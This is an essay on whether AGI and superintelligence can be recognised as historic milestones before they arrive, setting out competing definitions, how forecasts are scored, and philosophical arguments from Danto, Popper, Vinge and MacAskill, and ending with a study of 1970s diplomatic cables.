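# Can AGI and superintelligence be judged historic milestones before they arrive?

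## What is being judged, and what would make the judgement credible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). The term was at first used by a small group who thought their field had settled for programs that could do one thing, such as play chess. The leading AI companies now name AGI as their goal.

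People make strong claims about the importance of AGI and superintelligence, but they agree much less on what these systems are. Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, hold that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans "would mark a historic moment and a philosophical milestone", but they also say there is no clear framework for measuring how close anyone is to building one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) opens by describing AGI as possibly the most significant technological development in human history, and calls the term "frustratingly nebulous". Others rank advanced AI with agriculture or the industrial revolution. People also disagree about whether such systems already exist. In September 2026, George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but still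 lacks essential faculties by others. Two months later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun disputed this within hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

Historians argue about when and why the industrial revolution began, but rarely about whether it took place, and they ranked its importance after it had happened. AGI is being ranked before it arrives, so it is fair to ask what that ranking could be based on.

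### Three ways of defining AGI

One difficulty is that "AGI" has several meanings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, sorted its definitions in 2025 by whether they concern a system's behaviour in controlled settings, its internal workings, or its effects on the world.

Definitions by behaviour are the most common. In 2023 a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris published a scale called Levels of AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, describes the levels for general systems. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" begins at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Morris's group considered what a system can do, regardless of how it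 does it. They also did not require that the system be in use, since legal, ethical or safety concerns may keep a capable system off the market. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises these principles.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten equally weighted domains, following Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues use a different set of ten faculties and propose to place each system on the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

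So three groups define AGI by human-level performance, but each means a different set of humans. There is also no agreement on the tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that Morris's paper leaves open which tasks to use and how many of them make a system general. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes him and objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

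A second family of definitions concerns what goes on inside the system. Goertzel's early definition included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and many researchers still want to know whether a machine reasons, plans or understands causes as people do. Nobody can readily observe these things, so researchers use behaviour as a proxy, as in the Turing test. Engineers then build something that passes the test without the internal qualities it was meant to detect. François Chollet's definition doesn't fit neatly into either family. He equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and tests for it with puzzles that are easy for people and absent from the system's training data. The test is behavioural, but it is meant to measure learning rather than the skills a system already has.

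The third family defines AGI by its effects. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, cites a press report that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft equated AGI with systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. Transformative AI also belongs in this family. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately included systems that could do this while lacking many human abilities.

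This approach is attractive because most people care about effects. Narayanan and Kapoor object that an effect is not a property of an AI system. In their example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large medical experiments on people. Society would not allow this, so no laboratory test of the system alone could show that it does the researcher's job.

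These differences affect what it means to call AGI historic. If AGI means transformative AI, then "AGI will be a historic turning point" is true by definition, and the dispute is over whether any system will ever meet the definition. If it means a perfect score on a set of cognitive tests, we can check whether AGI has arrived, but we can't infer anything about its place in history from the score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure does not directly predict automation or the spread of the technology through the economy. Someone who argues that "AGI is near, and AGI will change everything" may be using the test-based sense in the first half and the effects-based sense in the second, in which case the argument fails even if each half is defensible.

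Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under the psychometric approach, Chollet's approach and a graded scale of capabilities. Under the economic definition the result was undetermined, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has independently repeated it, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. The general result, that the verdict depends on the definition, needs less support because the definitions plainly concern different quantities, and more evidence about what the systems can do would not by itself make the verdicts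 agree.

Superintelligence raises the same problems and one more. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the idea, wrote of machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". That definition requires both a high level of performance and a broad range of application, and a system can have one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google pointed out to Musser. He added that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call ASI. A single superhuman feat shows a system's level in one domain, but not its breadth.

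### What a milestone is

Here, a milestone is an event that people can observe and that changes what happens afterwards. The first nuclear explosion, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, is a clear example. The people present could tell that the device had worked without needing a definition of "nuclear explosion". Within a month, the United States had used two nuclear weapons on Japanese cities, the war ended, and a new international order began to form around the bomb.

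Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because success was observable and had an immediate impact. They expect AGI to have neither feature. They think no capability threshold has special significance, and that the economic effects must wait for decades of adaptation by firms and institutions. In their view, we can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. Sun similarly predicts that a company will announce AGI, people will argue over whether it counts, and the world outside will look as it did the day before. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

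This is a good argument against waiting for a single dramatic event, but a weaker one against calling AGI historic. Agriculture and the industrial revolution, the events people compare AI to, had no first day that anyone could have noticed, so a change can be enormous without containing any milestone. A machine might also reach 100% on a published test on a known date without anything going differently afterwards. The nuclear comparison does show that observability and impact need separate evidence, because the bomb is unusual in having supplied both almost at once.

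The claim about slow impact is also a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor base it on the history of electricity, computing and the internet. They allow that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, and that if it took off, there might be some sudden jumps in impact even with slow adoption elsewhere. So the retrospective view of AGI depends in part on a prediction about the economy, which has to be judged on economic evidence.

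### Four questions

The question of whether AGI will be a historic milestone combines four questions: when a system of a defined kind will exist (timing), whether anyone could tell that it existed (recognition), how much would change (effects), and how later generations would rank the event among others (historical standing).

Knowing for certain that a system would score 100% on the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues in 2030 would settle the timing question for that definition, but not whether people would recognise the system as AGI. Chollet might deny that it learned efficiently enough to count, and the company that built it might keep it private for a while, leaving outsiders nothing to examine. Its effects would also be uncertain. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, Sarma,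 Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. They note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 may both be correct. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification lagged its adoption by two to four decades, though they caution that software can spread much faster.

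Even if the economy of 2045 looked quite different, the historical standing of the 2030 system would still be undecided. Historians might date the change to an earlier model, treat the 2030 system as one episode in the longer history of computing, or decide that a war or a change in the climate mattered more to the century. The forecast of 2030 would be no less useful, but confidence about the date does not justify confidence about the economic effects or historical standing.

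Conversely, on Karnofsky's definition, a person could be fairly sure that AI will transform the economy and still have no opinion on whether any system will ever count as AGI.

### What makes a forecast credible

When a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, anyone can check the next day whether it rained. One day's result is little evidence of her skill, but she makes hundreds of forecasts, so we can count how often it rained on the days she gave 80%. If it rained on about 80% of those days, she is calibrated, meaning her stated probabilities match how often it rains.

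A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Over many days on which the true frequency is 80%, the forecaster who says 80% averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerated and said 100% on those days, she would score 0 on the wet ones and 1 on the dry ones, for an average of 0.20. The rule thus rewards people for stating the probability they actually believe.

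But calibration is not enough. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing specific about the next day. The 30% is the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens overall. That forecaster's average score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Anyone who claims to know more than the base rate has to average below 0.21 over many days.

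Forecasts of AGI run into difficulty at every step, starting with the definition of AGI. Suppose someone said in 2020 that there was an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. A judge who defines AGI by broad task performance might give that forecast a Brier score of 0.04 (lower is better), while one who requires the ability to store new long-term memories might give it 0.64. Forecasting platforms avoid this by writing down exact conditions in advance. As Sarma and colleagues note, this narrows the definition, and since a narrower definition is easier to meet, it probably makes the predicted dates earlier.

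The judgement also depends on a base rate, and it is far from obvious which class AGI belongs to. It could belong to the large class of technologies that their makers called revolutionary, or to the class of transitions on the scale of agriculture, which has perhaps two members. This choice sets the starting probability, and will often affect the judgement more than anything one learns afterwards about AI.

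Calibration is the hardest to establish, because AGI would arrive only once. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that it arrives by some date, another gives 20%, and it arrives. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.64. The outcome was four times as probable on the first forecast as on the second, so it is some evidence for the first, but it is almost no evidence about either person's calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still score 0.64 on one in five of their 20% forecasts, on average. A single forecast can only give an observed success rate of 0% or 100%, whereas with 25 independent forecasts at 80%, the rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect gross overconfidence.

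Asking for forecasts by several dates allows some of them to be scored before AGI arrives. A person who gives 10% by 2027, 30% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 has made three forecasts, and the first can be scored at its deadline whether or not AGI exists by then. But a single arrival date determines all three results, so they provide much less evidence than three independent trials would. A forecast of historical standing has no final scoring date, because later generations can keep revising their ranking.

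A forecaster's record on other questions is some evidence of how far to trust their forecasts of AGI. Forecasters can show that they are calibrated on whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named test by a named year, and anyone who does badly on such questions has no claim to trust on AGI. A good record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short, well-specified questions may not transfer to long, vague ones. No forecasts of AGI have been resolved, so we can't yet check whether it does.

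The remaining evidence is indirect, and different kinds bear on different questions. On historical standing, philosophers have argued over whether anyone can know that something is a turning point before its consequences have happened. Comparing what people called momentous in their own day with what later generations thought of it gives some idea of how often recognition succeeds. Old technology forecasts show how such predictions have tended to go wrong. Surveys and forecasting panels collect present opinion about dates, which can be checked against measured trends in what AI systems can do. The main evidence about effects is economic. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 that AGI or superintelligence had already arrived offer a current test of whether people can recognise such a milestone.

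## Philosophical arguments that a turning point cannot be known in advance

Several philosophers have argued that nobody can know an event is a turning point until its consequences have happened. If they are right, no survey or measurement of AI systems could let anyone know in advance that AGI will be historic. But a probability estimate can be justified without knowledge. A woman who holds one ticket in a thousand-ticket raffle does not know that she will lose, yet she would be right to put her chance of losing at 99.9%. An argument that nobody can know AGI's place in history therefore does not refute a 70% forecast that AGI will be historic, unless it also undermines the grounds for that forecast.

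### Danto and the ideal chronicler

In May 1618, Protestant nobles threw two imperial governors and their secretary out of a window of Prague Castle. Historians now say that the Thirty Years War began that year, but nobody at the castle could have known this, because its length lay in the future. The American philosopher Arthur Danto built an argument on such cases in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He called "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" a narrative sentence. As Chiel van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), a narrative sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. It is true only if the later event happens.

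Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what other people are thinking, and writes it all down immediately. The chronicler's record of 1618 would include the men thrown from a window in Prague and the intentions of everyone in the room, but not the fact that this began a thirty-year war. The chronicler would also record Isaac Newton's birth without knowing what he would do in physics. Danto argued that an event's historical significance depends on what comes after it, which the chronicler doesn't know, so even complete information about the present is not enough to know what the present will mean to historians. Suppose historians in 2100 write that a model released in 2028 began the automation of science. Nobody could have known that when the model was released, however thoroughly they had tested it.

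Van den Akker's example is the word "classic". In 1965 nobody could correctly have called Danto's book a classic. A reader who called it an instant classic would have been expressing enthusiasm, or reporting that the reviews were good. There may well have been evidence in 1965 that the book would become a classic, but not the evidence that supports the claim today, such as the new edition of 1985. Similarly, a company that calls its model historic on the day of release may have grounds for a prediction, but it can't have the grounds on which a historian would later agree.

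People do act with later stories in mind, and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought this showed that we live our stories before anyone tells them. Van den Akker replies that someone who anticipates a story doesn't yet know how it ends. In his example, the allies against Napoleon met at Chaumont in 1814, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, came away convinced that a great moral change was coming in Europe. The historian Glenda Sluga describes the same meeting as a step towards the modern international order. Castlereagh noticed that something important was happening, but he described it differently from how historians later would.

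Danto probably proved less than people often suppose. Adrian Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic* (2008), points out that "historical knowledge needs a standpoint in the future" can mean either that the knowledge must include what happened after the event or that the knower must live after it. Danto's examples support the first reading. Someone who claims to foresee history accepts that reading and denies the second, so Danto needs a further argument against them.

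Haddock also notes that Danto's class of narrative sentences is wide enough to include every statement about causes, even "the striking of the match caused the lighting of the match". When someone strikes a match, nobody knows for certain that it will light, since it may be damp. But anyone who has used half the box can make a good estimate of how likely it is to light. So even when a description depends on a later event, people can sometimes make a well-founded forecast of whether it will turn out to be true. The match differs from the window in Prague because people have struck a great many matches and understand how they work.

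*What did Danto show?* makes a different criticism, that Danto's problem isn't special to history. When a population of animals splits in two, biologists can't tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on many generations of descendants. The paper concludes that in such cases further study of the present adds nothing to our knowledge of what the event will explain. It says this matters little in practice, because everybody already knows that an explanation has to wait for the thing it explains. The paper deliberately leaves aside prediction, where further study of the present can help. For example, a biologist who learns that a new river separates the two groups has reason to think a new species more likely. Veli Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that Danto's thought experiment confuses the properties of events with the relations between them.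 A woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth, though nothing about her has changed, and someone who had examined her the day before would not have overlooked anything.

Danto's argument therefore mainly concerns historical standing. It doesn't apply to timing, because whether a system passes a given test in 2030 does not depend on what happens in 2060. It rules out knowing a system's standing in advance, but not estimating its probability. It also helps explain why forecasts of standing should be less confident than forecasts of timing. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a certain system will exist by 2035, a 50% chance that it would then transform the economy, and a 50% chance that historians would then date the transformation to that system rather than to an earlier or later one. The probability that the system becomes the milestone is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. These figures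 are invented, but each uncertain step in any such chain lowers the probability.

### Popper, MacIntyre and the prediction of new knowledge

Karl Popper's argument concerns the growth of knowledge. It comes from the preface to the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the idea that history follows laws from which a scientist could forecast its course. Popper had Marxism chiefly in mind. Mises Wire, an online publication of the Mises Institute, condenses the argument into three steps:

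1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. No rational method can predict the future growth of knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper reasoned that we can't anticipate today what we will only know tomorrow, because then we would already know it today. He argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and that the same holds for a society of predictors.

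MacIntyre gave a version of this argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because stating the prediction would require the concept.

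This seems right about the wheel, but it depends on how the Stone Age forecaster describes the invention. He could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way for one man to move a load that then took five. His friend could have checked that prediction, and he could have made it without inventing anything. Louis Mink, a philosopher of history quoted in *What did Danto show?*, made the same point about famine. We may predict that a famine will cause migration without knowing how many people will leave, when, or where they will go. Mink thought that every event might be predictable under some description, though never under all of them.

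People often predict achievements without knowing how they will be accomplished. When President Kennedy set the goal in 1961 of landing a man on the moon before the decade was out, it was clear what would count as success, although engineers had not yet chosen the method. Definitions of AGI by behaviour likewise describe what a system can do and leave its design open. Somebody can therefore forecast "a system that matches a well-educated adult on these ten kinds of ability" without knowing how to build it.

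But a clear description of a goal doesn't show that anyone can reach it. Alchemists could say exactly what the philosopher's stone would do. The human brain at least shows that a physical system can have general intelligence, but not that engineers will build another one by any particular date. Popper's argument retains some force here. Learning new skills from experience, without a further round of training, was an open research problem in 2025, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil, and anyone who could say exactly how it would be solved would already have solved it. A forecaster can still estimate the chance of a solution within five years from the number of people working on it, the partial results so far and how long comparable problems have taken. But if she doesn't know how many such problems remain, she should spread her probability over a wide range of dates.

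Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's remark that his argument leaves room for predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, as in economics. The argument excludes predictions of history only so far as new knowledge may influence the outcome. An economist can therefore forecast what employers would do if software could handle customer complaints at a tenth of the present cost. She can forecast less reliably what new occupations would appear, because some of them would depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. The argument therefore applies to effects as well as timing, and it implies that distant effects are the hardest to foresee.

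A missing concept can also prevent people from recognising something in front of them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales, examining the rocks for fossils. Neither noticed the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin wrote in 1842 that a burnt-down house did not tell its story more plainly than the valley did. *What did Danto show?* compares this with old astronomical photographs that turn out to include black holes. In both cases, observers had the evidence but lacked the concept they needed to make sense of it. People who argue today over whether a model is AGI may be making the same mistake, if later generations come to describe the 2020s with some concept that doesn't exist yet. This can't be ruled out, but according to the paper, new concepts usually come from pursuing the old investigations,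 so the possibility is a poor reason to give up on them.

### Vinge and minds greater than ours

The arguments so far would apply to any invention, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made one specific to superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in 1993, he borrowed the word "singularity" for the point at which our old models of the world stop working. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". To predict in detail what someone will do, you have to be able to follow their reasoning, and we couldn't follow the reasoning of minds much greater than ours. Since such minds would soon be shaping events, Vinge thought, we can't foresee what happens after they arrive.

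Vinge thought the arrival of superintelligence could be foreseen, and wrote in the same paper that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His argument is about the effects of superintelligence once it arrives. It applies much less to a system that only matches people, because we already live among several billion human minds and can predict some of what they do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, answered the general claim with an example from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) he imagined Garry Kasparov, then recently retired as the world's leading player, against an ordinary grandmaster who was no contender for the world championship. Both men were so far above Yudkowsky that he could not have told their levels of skill apart from their moves, and he would have guessed the same move for either of them in any position. Yet he could still predict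 that Kasparov would win, with a confidence that depended on how much the better player he took Kasparov to be. Chess ratings make this exact. Under the Elo system the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. With a difference of 400 points the stronger player should score about 0.91 per game. With a difference of 1,800 points, roughly that between a beginner and a champion, the figure is above 0.9999. A greater gap in skill makes the individual moves harder for the beginner to foresee and the result easier.

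The reply works well for chess because the beginner knows what counts as winning, knows that the champion wants to win, and has a record of past games. Her prediction fails if the champion is playing his small daughter and loses on purpose. It also fails in noughts and crosses, where any careful player can force a draw against a more intelligent opponent. Nobody can yet be sure what a superintelligence would be trying to achieve. There is no record of results, and we don't know which parts of the world resemble chess and which resemble noughts and crosses. Forecasting an election or curing a disease may be limited by chance, or by how long an experiment takes, rather than by reasoning.

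We can still predict that a system will probably achieve its aim if we know what that aim is, the system is much more capable than its opponents, and skill decides the outcome. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence, but the conditional forecast is enough to reject the claim that nothing can be said in advance. A forecaster who can't describe the world after superintelligence can still assign probabilities to broad outcomes, such as whether humans keep control of their governments or whether economic output doubles within ten years. She should spread her probabilities widely and expect to have left out some important outcome.

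Vinge's argument also doesn't suit a sceptic about AGI's importance, because its last premise is that greater minds would soon be shaping events. A sceptic who accepts this has conceded that superintelligence would matter enormously and is unsure only how. The sceptic could instead doubt the premise, because institutions might adopt such systems slowly or refuse to give them authority, but would then have no reason to accept Vinge's conclusion that the future after superintelligence is unpredictable.

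### Why AGI might be a label for retrospect

That doubt is central to the argument that Narayanan and Kapoor published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025. They reach their conclusion, that people can apply the label AGI only in retrospect, in four steps:

1. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have.
2. A usable definition has to refer to properties of the system itself.
3. The link between those properties and the effects is "tenuous", and depends heavily on the environment in which people put the system to work.
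4. Therefore, at the moment of release, it is not yet settled whether a system will transform anything.

If the label is supposed to mark the systems that transform the world, we can apply it only once they have done so.

They support the third step by distinguishing capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change its environment. They say Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, conflated the two when he described "powerful AI" as able both to prove unsolved theorems and to order materials and direct experiments. Proving theorems depends on the system itself, but it can order materials only if someone lets it. They also argue that if steam power were all an industrial revolution required, the Roman Empire would have had one.

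The reception of OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025, is evidence for their view. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, called o3 a "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities were very uneven. Others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that each side was thinking of different kinds of work, and the gap between general ability and practical usefulness is much wider for some kinds than for others.

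Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "tenuous" means. It might mean that the same system can have very different effects in different places, which is plainly true. Or it might mean that a system's properties tell us little about its effects, which is a much stronger claim and doesn't follow from the first. A vaccine illustrates the difference. Leaving aside the protection that vaccinated people give to others, the share of a population that a vaccine protects is

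efficacy × coverage

where efficacy is how well it works in the people who take it and coverage is the share who do. A vaccine with 90% efficacy and 10% coverage protects 9% of people, and so does one with 10% efficacy and 90% coverage. You can't read the effect off the laboratory result. But the result sets a ceiling, and anyone with a reasonable estimate of coverage can turn it into a forecast.

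Narayanan and Kapoor write that technical advances are necessary for economic impact, though not sufficient. Learning that a necessary advance has happened should therefore raise our probability of the impact, sometimes by a lot. Steam power was not enough in Rome, but an observer of Britain in 1780 could have drawn some evidence from the coal mines, the markets and the improving engines. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of o3 also suggests that the link between technical advances and economic impact varies by field. It is probably strong for writing software, where a program can be tested and copied in minutes, and weak for medicine, where a new treatment needs trials and doctors willing to use it.

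Even if AGI's effects are unsettled at release, it does not follow that a turning point cannot be known in advance. Chemists call a substance explosive before anybody has set it off, meaning that it would explode under stated conditions. AGI could be a similar label, for a system that would do most office work in firms that had reorganised to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody could build a test realistic enough to show this without first spreading the system through the economy. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it is a matter of degree, because we would learn more from a year's trial in fifty firms than from a laboratory test, though less than from full adoption.

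They also accept that some turning points could show warning signs. They recommend early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, though they point out that definitions of AGI don't track it. Such systems are useful only if people can detect a change before its consequences arrive.

So the retrospective argument is a sound objection to treating a company's announcement of AGI as proof that the world has changed. It applies to claims about AGI's effects, and to claims that AGI has arrived when AGI is defined by those effects. People can still recognise a system that meets a published behavioural standard and estimate well-founded probabilities for its effects.

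### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries would be the most dangerous and decisive that humanity ever faces. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that such a claim is very unlikely to be true. Unlike Danto and Popper, he argues about probabilities, so his argument also applies to people who only estimate that a turning point is coming and don't claim to know it. He addresses claims about historical importance, in particular the view, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the first superintelligence could fix the values that govern the whole of the future. On that view, its creation would be the most important event in history.

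MacAskill defines how influential a time is by how much expected good a person could do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly at that time, rather than investing it for later. He then asks how likely it is, before looking at any particular evidence, that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. He assumes that people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who ever exists. For example, if all you know about yourself is that you live in Scotland, the chance that you are among the hundred funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. If humanity spreads to other stars, there might be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance of being among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it would still be one in a hundred million.

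An event's low prior probability isn't always a reason to doubt that it happened. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe our eyes when somebody deals it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the belief that one lives at the hinge of history "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning could easily explain it. Present events are easier to picture than distant ones, and people who want a danger taken seriously have a motive to exaggerate it. His example is Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his king to conquer the rival states in "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example fits the argument imperfectly, because Li Si exaggerated but correctly identified a milestone. Qin unified China in 221 BC, and historians still treat the unification as the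 beginning of the Chinese empire.

To say how much evidence would be needed, MacAskill uses the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case for a coming hinge rests on informal arguments about the future, and MacAskill can't see why they should count for more than a good trial, let alone three million times as much.

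Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill calculates this starting probability for the wrong question, because he takes it for granted that humanity survives and that a vast population follows us. Parfit called our time a hinge because survival was in doubt. If we are unsure how many people there will be, we have to calculate the probability for each possible population size and then average the results. Dividing one by the average population can give a far smaller number. Suppose that a raffle has either one ticket or a million, with equal probability, and you hold one of them. The average number of tickets is about 500,000, but your chance of winning is slightly over one half, because half the time yours is the only ticket.

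Mogensen applies this to people. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. Raising the probability to one in ten would still take a Bayes factor of about 8,600, so Mogensen's correction greatly weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

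MacAskill's second argument is that people in the future will probably be more influential than we are, because knowledge keeps growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms and knew nothing of most threats to humanity, so she could do less good with her money than we can. Mogensen finds this argument hard to assess because it is unclear what counts as spending and what as investing. Someone in 1600 who paid for a lasting change in her society's values might have been doing either. He also points out that the argument assumes we are more influential than everyone before us, the kind of claim that MacAskill's first argument gives us reason to distrust.

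The starting probability depends heavily on the exact claim. MacAskill concedes that rapid economic growth makes our time unusual in a way that might matter. Such growth can't continue indefinitely, since even 2% a year for 10,000 years would yield 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period of rapid growth, he says, then there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. Spreading that 10% evenly over a hundred centuries gives this century one chance in a thousand. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different starting probability, which gives more weight to early generations, but MacAskill rejects it as too sensitive to the choice of comparison group.

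A moment can be a historic milestone without being the most influential there will ever be. Agriculture and the industrial revolution were both milestones, and at most one of them could be the most influential. If we count those two as the only transitions of their size in roughly a hundred centuries, the crude base rate is one in fifty per century. The table compares these claims, and its last column is calculated from the rule above.

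| Claim | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| The same, looking only forward, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,600 |
| This century is the most influential of all, given the point about growth | 1 in 1,000 | about 110 |
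| This century contains a transition on the scale of agriculture or industry | 1 in 50 | about 5 |

A Bayes factor of 5 is modest, and ordinary evidence about technology and the economy might provide it. But MacAskill's point about fishiness limits how much a persuasive argument can add. Suppose that in one century out of twenty, thoughtful people would find good-looking reasons to believe, wrongly, that they were living through a great transition. Then the fact that thoughtful people believe this now can't supply a Bayes factor above 20, because it is at most twenty times as probable if they are right as if they are wrong. That would be enough for the last row of the table but no other. If such false alarms happen in half of all centuries, the limit is 2, and general agreement that AGI will be historic is not enough even for the last row.

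## Whether people at the time have recognised turning points

Transitions as large as the adoption of agriculture are too rare for us to measure how often people have wrongly believed they were living through one. Smaller turning points are common, though, and for American foreign policy in the 1970s we have records of both what officials treated as important at the time and what historians later selected.

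### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and three colleagues, 2019) compares how important events seemed at the time with how important historians later judged them to be. It uses 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979, most of them about routine business such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of these cables, or about one in 1,133, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, an official series that must by law give a thorough and reliable account of American policy. The study counts those 1,723 cables as historic.

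Nobody had asked the diplomats which cables would prove historic, so the team inferred their opinion from how they had marked each one. After reading hundreds of cables, the team picked out 22 kinds of marking that seemed to show importance or the lack of it, and gave each a weight. A secret classification raised a cable's score, as did the label "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see it. A tag for administrative business lowered the score. Cables above a chosen threshold counted as ones that people at the time had called historic.

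Two measures describe how well such calls turn out. Precision is the share of the events called historic that prove to be so, and recall is the share of the historic events that somebody called historic. Someone who calls everything historic has perfect recall and almost no precision. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

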